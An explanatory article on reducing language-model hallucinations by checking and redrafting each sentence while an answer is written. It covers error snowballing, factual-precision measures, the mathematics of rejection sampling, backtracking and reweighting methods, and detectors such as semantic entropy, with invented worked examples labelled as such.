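# Rejecting and Resampling Hallucinated Segments While a Language Model Writes

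## How false statements enter a long answer and spread

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write several hundred fluent words on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. These false statements are usually called hallucinations. Rejecting and resampling is one way to reduce them. The model writes a long answer in short pieces, and the system checks each piece before going on, discarding and redrafting any that fail. Researchers have built such systems since 2023. One argument for checking during the writing, rather than correcting the finished answer, is that an early false sentence makes later ones more likely. The evidence for this is more mixed than the papers relying on it tend to suggest.

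### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given everything in front of it (the user's question and its own answer so far), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

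P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

Older text generators worked from an explicit plan of the content. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Know When To Stop* that current ones have no such structure fixed in advance. Ordinary generation also never revises earlier text, so each token the software picks stays and affects the probability of everything after it.

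A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to sum to one, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising it to 2 takes their square roots instead, giving about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 after rescaling. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produces the same text from the same prompt every time, so a system has to sample at a temperature above zero to get a different second draft.

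### Hallucinations, claims and factual precision

People use "hallucination" for two faults that need different checks. Suppose someone gives a model a company's annual report and asks for a summary. The report puts the company's founding in 1962 and the summary has 1926, or the summary adds that the head office overlooks the Danube, which may be true but appears nowhere in the report. In both cases the supplied document does not support the statement. If the user asks about the company without supplying any document, the only standard left is whether the statement is true of the world, and a checker has to find its own evidence. Researchers at first used the word for departures from a source text and later stretched it to cover falsehoods in general, according to Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*

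Kim and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model presents with confidence. By their definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1926" is an expression of uncertainty, not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. Only 35% of the 91 hallucination papers they audited make this distinction. They also divide confident errors into two types by asking the question again with different wording, instructions and temperatures. They call the error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. Resampling has some chance of correcting a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer, but with a confabulation it mostly produces a different wrong answer. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, those meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

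Measuring any of this takes a unit smaller than the sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found that a sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their unit is the "atomic fact", a short statement carrying one piece of information. A plainer word is claim. The FActScore of a single answer is

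number of claims the knowledge source supports ÷ number of claims in the answer,

and a model's score is the average over all the prompts it answers. This share is the answer's factual precision. Refusals drop out of the average, and the score takes no account of how much an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, then paid annotators to split the answers into claims and check each against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT, and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine. For ChatGPT, the share fell from 80% for the most familiar people to 16% for the least familiar. These scores for 2023 systems are long out of date, but most later work on long answers still uses the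 same measure or a close variant.

### Snowballing

An invented case shows how one error can produce several. Edda Marwick, a botanist, was born in Leith in 1931, spent her career on mosses and died in 2004. A model writes:

> Edda Marwick was born in Leith in 1931. She was a Scottish architect. Her best-known building is the public library in Dundee. She taught at a school of architecture and won a national prize for housing design. She died in 2004.

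Of the eight claims here (place of birth, year of birth, nationality, profession, building, teaching post, prize, year of death), four are true, so factual precision is 50%. But the false claims are hardly separate mistakes. Once the text says "architect", a building is a likely next topic, and any building the model names will be wrong. If the software had drawn "botanist" in the second sentence, herbaria and field trips would have been more likely topics, and some of the later claims might have been true. The year of death is still correct because it has nothing to do with her profession.

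Annotators in the FActScore study saw something like this snowballing. Besides "supported" and "not supported", they could label a claim "irrelevant" if it had no bearing on the person. In answers from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, most irrelevant claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Irrelevant claims made up about 14% of the claims in InstructGPT's answers and about 10% in ChatGPT's.

The term "snowballing" comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which set out to show that a model will write falsehoods it can recognise as false. The paper used three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a given number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. These questions are hard to answer in a single step, yet GPT-4 and ChatGPT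 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified that answer. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and factorised it as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false justification in a new session, without the original answer. For example, they asked whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So in most cases the model could judge the claim correctly when asked about it separately, and the wrong opening word had led it to make the false claim.

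The test design gives two reasons to discount the figures a little. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the right answer in the other two sets was always no, so the low scores (16.6% correct for GPT-4) partly reflect a leaning towards one answer. The right answer to the decisive follow-up question was also no, so a model inclined to say no would have passed without working anything out. Still, simple ignorance doesn't easily explain why models treated the same claim differently in context and on its own.

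Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates about as high as before, presumably because the wrong first word was too probable for a little more randomness to change it. Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Reasoning models now work this way by default. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong after reasoning, about 95% of those failures contained a snowballed claim, typically one that followed from a mistake in an earlier step.

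### Do early errors cause the later ones?

For ordinary prose, unlike yes/no puzzles, most of the evidence is about where errors fall, and the pattern is consistent. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each by hand. A sentence was more often false when an earlier sentence in the article was false, and they concluded that hallucination causes further hallucination. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, collected biographies from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and other models and sorted the sentences by their position in the answer. The share of supported claims was highest at the start. For two Mistral models that share hardly changed, though the number of unsupported claims still rose towards the end.

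Spataru and colleagues measured how cleanly the true claims in a biography come before the false ones. They tried every point where the biography could be cut in two, averaged the share of true claims before the cut with the share of false claims after it, and kept the highest average. A perfect true-then-false ordering scores 1, and a text with no clear separation scores around 0.5. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 0.78 over 500 biographies. In 37% of them, the best cut fell within the first tenth of the claims.

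None of this establishes snowballing, because a different process would produce the same pattern. A biography usually opens with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and moves on to schools, prizes and minor posts, which appear rarely or never. If the model is less accurate about rarer facts, later sentences will be worse even if no sentence influences another. Min and colleagues listed both explanations as likely causes of the decline they saw. The finding that errors follow errors has a similar weakness. If the training data covers a topic poorly, the model will write false sentences throughout the answer, and they will follow one another whether or not one led to the next.

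One way to separate the explanations is to fix the order of the facts in the prompt. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) on 600 prompts, each asking for five specified facts about one topic. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth. The models answered correctly 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% of the time after four right answers in a row. Since the prompt fixed the order, the models could not have chosen to start with the facts they knew best. That counts against the exhaustion explanation, but less than it might seem, because another model wrote the questions from a Wikipedia article and may well have asked for the prominent facts first. Runs of right and wrong answers would also occur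 if some topics were easier than others.

Another approach is to supply the missing knowledge. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages to write from. Unsupported claims became much rarer but still increased later in the answer, which the researchers attributed to errors propagating. The result suggests propagation, but the models may also have run out of relevant material in the passages.

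The most direct test comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies, altered the first sentence of each to make it false, and let the model continue from the altered version. If early errors snowball, the rest of the biography should get worse. It barely changed:

| Factual precision | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
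|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

They also tested whether errors cluster within an answer by comparing each claim with the average for its own biography, which removes most of the distortion from hard topics. The claim right after a false one was slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect did not extend to later claims.

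Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers are less precise, with precision falling from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Length itself did not cause the drop, since a 200-word section on a person's career was equally accurate after 100 words of preceding text and after 400. The amount the model had to write about one subject did matter. Answers with 400 words split evenly between two topics were 2.3 to 2.9 points more precise than answers with 400 words on a single topic, such as early life. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones.

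That conclusion looks right for biographies by GPT-4o, but it may not rule out snowballing, because the falsified openings were mild. The example in the paper changes Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day but still calls him an American actor, and little in the rest of a biography depends on an exact birth date. After the alteration, 83% of the claims in the opening sentences were still true. In the Marwick biography, the error was in her profession, on which half the text depended, and in the yes/no experiments it was the answer that the whole explanation had to support. Changing Ford's profession, for example to architect, would have been a harder test.

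Together, the experiments suggest that early errors do damage when later text has to build on them, and that many errors in ordinary factual prose are not of that kind. Papers proposing new methods often make broader claims. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the premise that early factual errors compound as the model writes. When errors snowball, a system that rejects segments prevents several later false sentences by catching one. But if the model has run out of facts, rejecting a false sentence removes only that sentence, and the model has to write the replacement with the same shortage of facts.

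### How often current models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so instead of inventing one, and current models differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a share of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

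These rates cover only the questions a model did not get right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, a model that guesses 59% of the time produces about 24 false answers, and one that guesses 4% of the time produces one or two.

It is uncertain how well the figures apply to long answers, because declining a direct question is a different task from noticing, halfway through a paragraph, that the next detail should be left out. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked their small models for the same facts singly and in groups of five. For roughly a quarter of the facts, the model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and in most of these cases it was right when the question was asked alone.

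## Drafting, checking and redrafting one segment at a time

A model can often judge a claim correctly on its own even when it got the same claim wrong in a longer answer. Software can use that judgement, or any other check, while the answer is still in progress. It needs a model to write, a detector to judge, and a rule for where one segment ends and the next begins. In the examples below a segment is one sentence. The steps are:

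1. Start with the user's question and an empty answer.
2. Sample one segment from the model, given the question and the answer so far. This is a draft.
3. Run the detector on the draft.
4. If the draft passes, add it to the answer. Stop if the answer is now complete, and otherwise go back to step 2 for the next segment.
5. If the draft fails, delete it and go back to step 2 for another draft of the same segment. Once the failures use up the retry budget, switch to a fallback, such as leaving the segment out or ending the answer there.

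In the biography of Edda Marwick, the detector checks "She was a Scottish architect" before the model has written anything about a library in Dundee.

In this basic version, the model samples its second draft from the same probabilities as the deleted first draft, so it may well write "architect" again.

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) builds the system SHARS around this loop. SHARS can use any hallucination detector in step 3. Other researchers use the loop to steer a model towards answers that people prefer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and the STARS algorithm (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) use a reward model, which scores text for quality or safety instead of checking its facts.

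### What comes out of the loop

The loop is a form of rejection sampling, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceptance rejection method* traces to John von Neumann. For example, someone who wants a random whole number from 1 to 5 can roll a six-sided die and reroll any 6. The other five numbers stay equally likely, and the process takes 1.2 rolls on average.

The general version uses a distribution g that is easy to sample to draw from a target distribution f that is hard to sample directly. It needs a constant M large enough that f(x) ≤ M × g(x) for every x. The method draws x from g, accepts it with probability f(x) ÷ (M × g(x)), and draws again if x is rejected. The accepted values follow f exactly, and each takes M draws on average.

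In the writing loop, the easy distribution is the model's own. Write p(s | prefix) for the probability that the model drafts segment s after the question and the text so far, and a(s) for the probability that the detector accepts s in that position. A given draft is s and also passes with probability p(s | prefix) × a(s). Adding this up over all possible segments gives the acceptance rate:

Z = Σ p(s | prefix) × a(s)

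For s to win on the k-th draft, the first k − 1 drafts must fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1). Summing over every k gives the distribution of accepted segments:

q(s | prefix) = p(s | prefix) × a(s) ÷ Z

The mean number of drafts is 1/Z. This is the classical method with M = 1/Z, except that the detector determines the target instead of someone specifying it beforehand.

Here is a made-up case, in which the model has three ways to write the second sentence about Marwick:

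| Draft says she was | Model's probability p | Acceptance probability a | p × a | Share of accepted sentences q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an architect | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| a botanist | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 75% |
| a painter | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 11% |

The acceptance rate is 0.36, so the loop needs 2.8 drafts on average. The true sentence makes up 30% of drafts and 75% of accepted ones. A quarter of the accepted sentences are still false because this detector makes mistakes. The loop also cannot produce anything the model would never write, so if "botanist" had probability zero, even a perfect detector would not help. This is roughly the case for the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations, where no rewording of the question gets the right answer.

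When the detector gives a fixed yes or no, a(s) is 1 or 0, and the segments that pass keep their relative probabilities. Some systems use values in between. Li, Wang and colleagues set a threshold τ for the reward model's score r. A segment that reaches the threshold always passes, and one that falls short passes with probability exp((r − τ)/β). A segment that falls short by β has a 37% chance of passing. As β shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches a plain cutoff at τ.

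### Why rejecting early is cheaper

Redrafting one sentence at a time can take far less writing than checking the whole answer and starting again if anything is wrong. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each passes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All ten pass with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so the model must write 9.3 complete answers on average, or about 93 sentences, to get one that passes. If it redrafts only the sentences that fail, it writes each sentence 1/0.8 = 1.25 times on average, for a total of 12.5 sentences.

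Two separate savings make up the difference. One comes from stopping at the first failure instead of finishing an answer that is already spoilt. The other comes from keeping the sentences that passed. A system could take only the first saving, by checking each sentence as it appears and restarting from an empty page whenever one fails:

| Procedure | Sentences written per clean answer |
|---|---|
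| Write all ten, then check | 93 |
| Check each sentence, restart the answer at the first failure | 42 |
| Check each sentence, redraft only the one that failed | 12.5 |

The gap widens quickly with length. At twenty sentences the first procedure needs about 1,735 sentences and the last needs 25.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove the same point with a toy model that writes D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the string of all zeros is acceptable. On average, rejecting whole strings takes D × 2^D calls to the model (10,240 for ten symbols), while rejecting symbol by symbol takes 2D (20 for ten symbols).

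Their proof assumes a perfect "process verifier", which reports whether an unfinished string can still become an acceptable one. A hallucination detector checks only whether the text so far is sound. If truth is the only requirement, the difference is small, because a true beginning can nearly always be followed by something true. The difference matters more when estimating how likely the model is to continue truthfully.

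Checking also takes compute, so smaller segments are not necessarily better. Li, Wang and colleagues say that methods that score complete answers discard much of the text the language model generates, while methods that score every candidate token call the reward model too often.

### A sound opening can lead somewhere bad

Restarting the whole answer at the first failed sentence gives the same mix of answers as checking at the end, because either way an answer is kept only if every sentence passes on its first draft. Redrafting only the failed sentence gives a different mix.

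Suppose the model opens its biography of Marwick in one of two ways, with equal probability. Opening A is that she studied mosses, and opening B is that she wrote several books. Assume both are true and both pass the check. After A, the model can continue with claims it is unlikely to get wrong, so its next sentence passes with probability 0.9. After B, it tends to name the books and usually gets the titles wrong, so its next sentence passes with probability 0.1.

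If the system rejects whole two-sentence answers, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of attempts open with A and pass, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 open with B and pass. So 90% of the accepted answers begin with A. If the system rejects sentence by sentence, it has already accepted the opening when a second sentence fails. It redrafts only the second sentence until one passes, so half of the finished answers begin with B.

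The saving also disappears in this example. Whole-answer rejection needs an average of two attempts of two sentences each, or four sentences. Segment-wise rejection writes one opening, then an average of 1.1 drafts after A or 10 after B, or 6.6 sentences overall. The ten-sentence calculation assumed that every sentence had the same pass rate whatever came before it. When some openings lead to subjects the model knows little about, redrafting one sentence can take more writing than starting again.

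Botta and colleagues give an even simpler case. A model writes three symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only 111 is forbidden. Whole-string rejection produces each of the seven remaining strings one-seventh of the time. Symbol-by-symbol rejection has nothing to reject until the model has written 11, and then it rejects any 1, so the third symbol is always 0. As a result, 110 appears a quarter of the time, and each of the other six strings appears an eighth of the time.

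Whether this matters depends on what the user needs. Botta and colleagues point out that for a mathematical proof or a piece of code, one good result is often enough, and its probability under the original model doesn't matter. The same could be said of a biography if the detector were perfect, because it would accept only true sentences after either opening, though answers that open with B would still use more drafts. With an imperfect detector, each extra draft also gives a false book title another chance to be accepted. The distortion therefore concentrates drafting and checking on the parts of an answer where the model is least reliable.

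### Looking ahead, going back and reweighting

To reproduce the whole-answer mix without writing whole answers, the system would have to judge an opening by the probability that the rest of the answer will pass, which researchers call the opening's value. In the example, A has value 0.9 and B has value 0.1. If the system always accepts A and accepts B one time in nine, 90% of answers begin with A, as they should.

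*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that stepwise rejection is exact when it uses the true values at every step. These values are unknown in practice, but a system can estimate them by training a small network on how sampled continuations turned out. Small errors in the estimates may add up over a long text.

Their example is a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where c is forbidden. A correct sampler would produce a and b equally often. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The sampler then writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. This difference is hard to notice in a single letter, but over 400 letters it adds about 9.5 extra a's on average, roughly one standard deviation of the count. The estimates therefore have to be more accurate for longer texts to keep the overall error small.

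In another of their examples, a judge's estimates are correct but arrive one step late. Stepwise rejection gets no benefit from this judge, because each estimate applies to the previous piece, not the one under review. The same could happen with facts. A vague sentence may pass, and only the next one reveals that it was about the wrong person. The basic loop can reject the new sentence, but it cannot go back to the one that caused the error.

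Botta and colleagues tested a system that goes back when its verifier rejects a token. The system erases the last several tokens, including some the verifier had accepted, and rewrites that stretch with the model's most probable choices. A fixed quota limits how often it can do this.

The researchers trained a small language model to write balanced brackets and collected beginnings that were correct so far but had led the model to make a mistake at the next token. Ordinary sampling from these beginnings completed 33% of the strings correctly. Going back one token before continuing raised this only to 37%, while going back eight raised it to 79%. Much of the difficulty came from text that contained no error, as with opening B. The researchers forced the system to go back in these runs. When a trained verifier triggered going back instead, up to four times and six tokens at a time, accuracy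 reached 92%.

The gains were smaller on less hand-picked material. On 10,000 new bracket prompts, backtracking cut the number of errors from 462 to 200 under plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the sampler already ignored the least probable tokens. When CodeLlama, a code-writing model from Meta, generated test cases for a Python function, backtracking raised the share of requested cases that were correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a verifier that answered at random, the share was 66.3%. This suggests that the real verifier's judgement made the difference, but the baseline's standard error of 4.2 points is nearly as large as the gain.

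Erasing text this way helps the model out of a bad position, but it does not restore the whole-answer mix. Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm, VGB, that does. At each step, VGB randomly either adds a piece of text or erases the latest one. The chance of adding a particular piece is proportional to the model's probability for that piece times the estimated value of the resulting text. The chance of erasing is proportional to the estimated value of the current text.

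Suppose the estimates rate openings A and B as equally good. From A, the algorithm moves on to a second sentence that passes the check with weight 0.9 and returns to the start with weight 1, so it moves on 47% of the time. From B, the weights are 0.1 and 1, so it moves on only 9% of the time. If it runs for long enough, 90% of the finished answers it visits begin with A, even though the estimates rated the openings equally. The guarantee requires an exact check of the finished text, and the number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the number of segments. This takes a lot of computation if every step calls a large model and a fact checker.

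The remaining option is to accept the loop's biased choices and correct for them with weights. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) deals with text that must obey a strict rule. If no word may exceed five letters, for instance, a model can write "30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule and then have no sensible way to continue. The acceptance rate Z drops sharply at that point, which serves as a warning.

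Their system writes several texts in parallel and multiplies each text's weight by Z at every step. In the Marwick example, texts that begin with A get a weight of 0.9 and texts that begin with B get 0.1. Choosing among the finished texts in proportion to weight then gives one that begins with A 90% of the time. The full procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, also drops low-weight texts along the way and copies promising ones, so it does less work on texts that are unlikely to be chosen.

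The system does not know Z, but it can estimate it from the number of rejections. Dividing 1 by the number of drafts overestimates Z on average. If Z is 0.5, the average estimate is 0.69. Lipkin and colleagues remove this bias by drafting until a second segment passes, though the text keeps only the first. With n total rejections, the estimate is 1/(n + 1). For example, three rejections before the first success and five more before the second would give 1/9.

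That formula is for simple rejection. Their faster, adaptive version removes each rejected token from the list so that the system never draws it twice, which requires a different formula. Removing rejected candidates works less well for sentences, because the system can still draw a paraphrase of a false sentence it has rejected.

They compared three ways of generating text on five tasks, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The scores run from 0 to 1:

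| Task | No checking | Token-by-token rejection | Rejection with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents (structured data) | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Formal planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Strings that match a pattern | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

Weights made no real difference on the last two tasks, where the checker accepts a beginning only if some valid ending exists, so the system rarely reaches a dead end. Weights helped on the other three, where the checker could accept a beginning that was likely to fail later. A hallucination detector is more like the checkers in those three tasks, because it judges what the model has written and not what it will have to write next. But the rules in these tasks concern form, which a program can check exactly and with little computation. Estimating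 Z for factual sentences would mean running a slower and less reliable detector on extra drafts that the system then discards.

### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

Researchers also use the term "rejection sampling" for best-of-N, in which a model writes N complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023), for example, uses the term for choosing among 16 or 64 complete descriptions of an image. Best-of-N generates a fixed number of answers and always returns one, even when all of them are bad. If each answer has ten sentences and each sentence has a 0.8 chance of passing, writing ten answers takes 100 sentences and yields at least one clean answer only 68% of the time. Best-of-N also cannot combine the good first half of one answer with the good second half of another.

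*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method related to best-of-N, in which the model reads several of its own answers and picks the most consistent. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers, factual precision fell for all six models, by 0.1 to 2.1 points. This result is better evidence of how well the models judge long answers than of how well best-of-N works with a good detector.

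Other systems edit a finished answer. The editor can then use the whole text, which helps with contradictions between distant sentences, but it must also replace or delete everything the model has built on an early error. Cheng and colleagues tested a self-refinement method, in which a model reworks its own answers. On LongFact, the recall score, which counts true facts up to a target of 128, fell by 11 to 26 points for five of the six models, while their precision changed by between −5.0 and +1.5 points.

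Contrastive decoding works on individual tokens rather than segments. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and DoLa, the best-known method of this kind, compares the next-token predictions of a late layer with those of an earlier one. It favours tokens whose probability rises between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. Because DoLa adjusts the probabilities before the software picks a token, it has no completed claim to check or redraft. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, its precision on LongFact was within half a point of greedy decoding's.

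Retrieval before writing means searching for relevant documents and putting them in the prompt. This changes p(s | prefix), so true sentences become more likely to appear among the drafts. It does not check whether the model follows the documents, and Tu and colleagues still found unsupported claims in answers written from Wikipedia passages. Retrieval can also support rejection, because a detector can compare each draft with the documents. SHARS needs no outside sources, but Li, Channing and colleagues describe it as compatible with web search and knowledge bases.

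Speculative decoding also has a rejection step, but its purpose is to generate text faster. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model evaluates them all at once. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a component called the rejection sampler accepts or rejects each proposed token by comparing the two models' probabilities. After a rejection, it draws a "recovered" token from an adjusted distribution.

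Suppose the next word can only be "moss" or "fern". The small model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The software always accepts "fern" and accepts "moss" half the time, writing "fern" whenever it rejects "moss". "Moss" therefore appears with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "fern" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which match the large model's probabilities. If the large model gives a false word a high probability, speculative decoding keeps that probability. A hallucination detector used in place of this acceptance rule would reject the word because it is false, deliberately changing the large model's distribution.

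## Ways to check a segment before the answer is finished

The drafting loop can use any detector, but the choice strongly affects which segments it accepts. A detector can base its judgment on the model's confidence, other answers by the same model, the numbers the model computes internally, or outside documents. Detectors also differ in how much text they need before they can judge.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false statement as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't determine the rejection threshold. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because some are computed over whole answers and others over single claims or names.

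### The model's own confidence

The evidence that takes the least computation to obtain is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This evidence is weak, because a token can be improbable just because the model could have phrased the same fact in many ways. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.71 for perplexity, a standard summary of these probabilities, on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B.

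Another check that takes little compute is to ask the model whether the draft is true. This worked well in the snowballing experiments, but those tested claims such as "13 is a factor of 9,677", which a model can work out again. A model can only recall a botanist's year of birth, so its answer to a question about that date draws on the same memory that produced the draft. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of a model's stated confidence varied strongly with the task and the model.

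### Disagreement between samples

If a model knows a fact, it should give the same answer every time. If it is guessing, its answers should vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question x, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

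SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. The full version gets P(c | x) by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well.

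Suppose a model answers a question about someone's year of birth five times, with 1955, 1955, 1955, 1960 and 1958. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0 nats, and five different years have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, the highest possible value for five samples.

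Another language model groups the answers by judging whether two answers imply each other, given the question. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group. The grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The method put these in separate groups, so it counted a difference that didn't matter as uncertainty.

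Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question, each about a sentence long. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether the main one is true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse on types of questions that weren't in its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

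Semantic entropy relies on errors varying from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists however the question is asked. Semantic entropy gives a consistently repeated falsehood a score of 0, the same as a well-known truth. As Sebastian Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

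Long answers pose a further problem because the user hasn't asked a separate question for each sentence. Farquhar and colleagues explain that if a model redrafts the next sentence several times, one draft may describe a person's family and another the person's profession. These drafts differ in meaning, so their entropy can be high even if the model knows every fact in them. A rejection loop therefore can't simply treat disagreement between its successive drafts as a sign of error.

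One method splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the system computes the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. If all three new answers are 1955, the entropy is 0.56 when the draft says 1958 and 0 when it says 1955. But when the new answers disagree with each other, every draft has high entropy, so the loop will keep rejecting drafts until the model writes about something else.

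Semantic entropy was better at ranking true claims above false ones than asking the model directly, in a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. HalluSE, the detector in SHARS, also uses an adapted form of semantic entropy to detect hallucinations.

A larger comparison was less favourable to the question-writing step. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and short articles on science and geography, then tested detectors on the individual claims and sentences. One method skips the questions. It samples ten more complete answers to the user's prompt and averages the probability, estimated by a small language model, that each of them implies the claim. If eight of ten other biographies clearly imply that Marwick was a botanist and two clearly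 don't, the claim scores about 0.8. The ranges below run across the five models, using the best version of each method:

| What the detector compares | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| A claim with other complete answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Several answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| A sentence with other complete answers | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
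| Several answers to questions about the sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the questions' weakness to claims that are too small. Their example is the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give several different correct answers to a question about her profession. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger pieces of text as claims, which may explain their better results.

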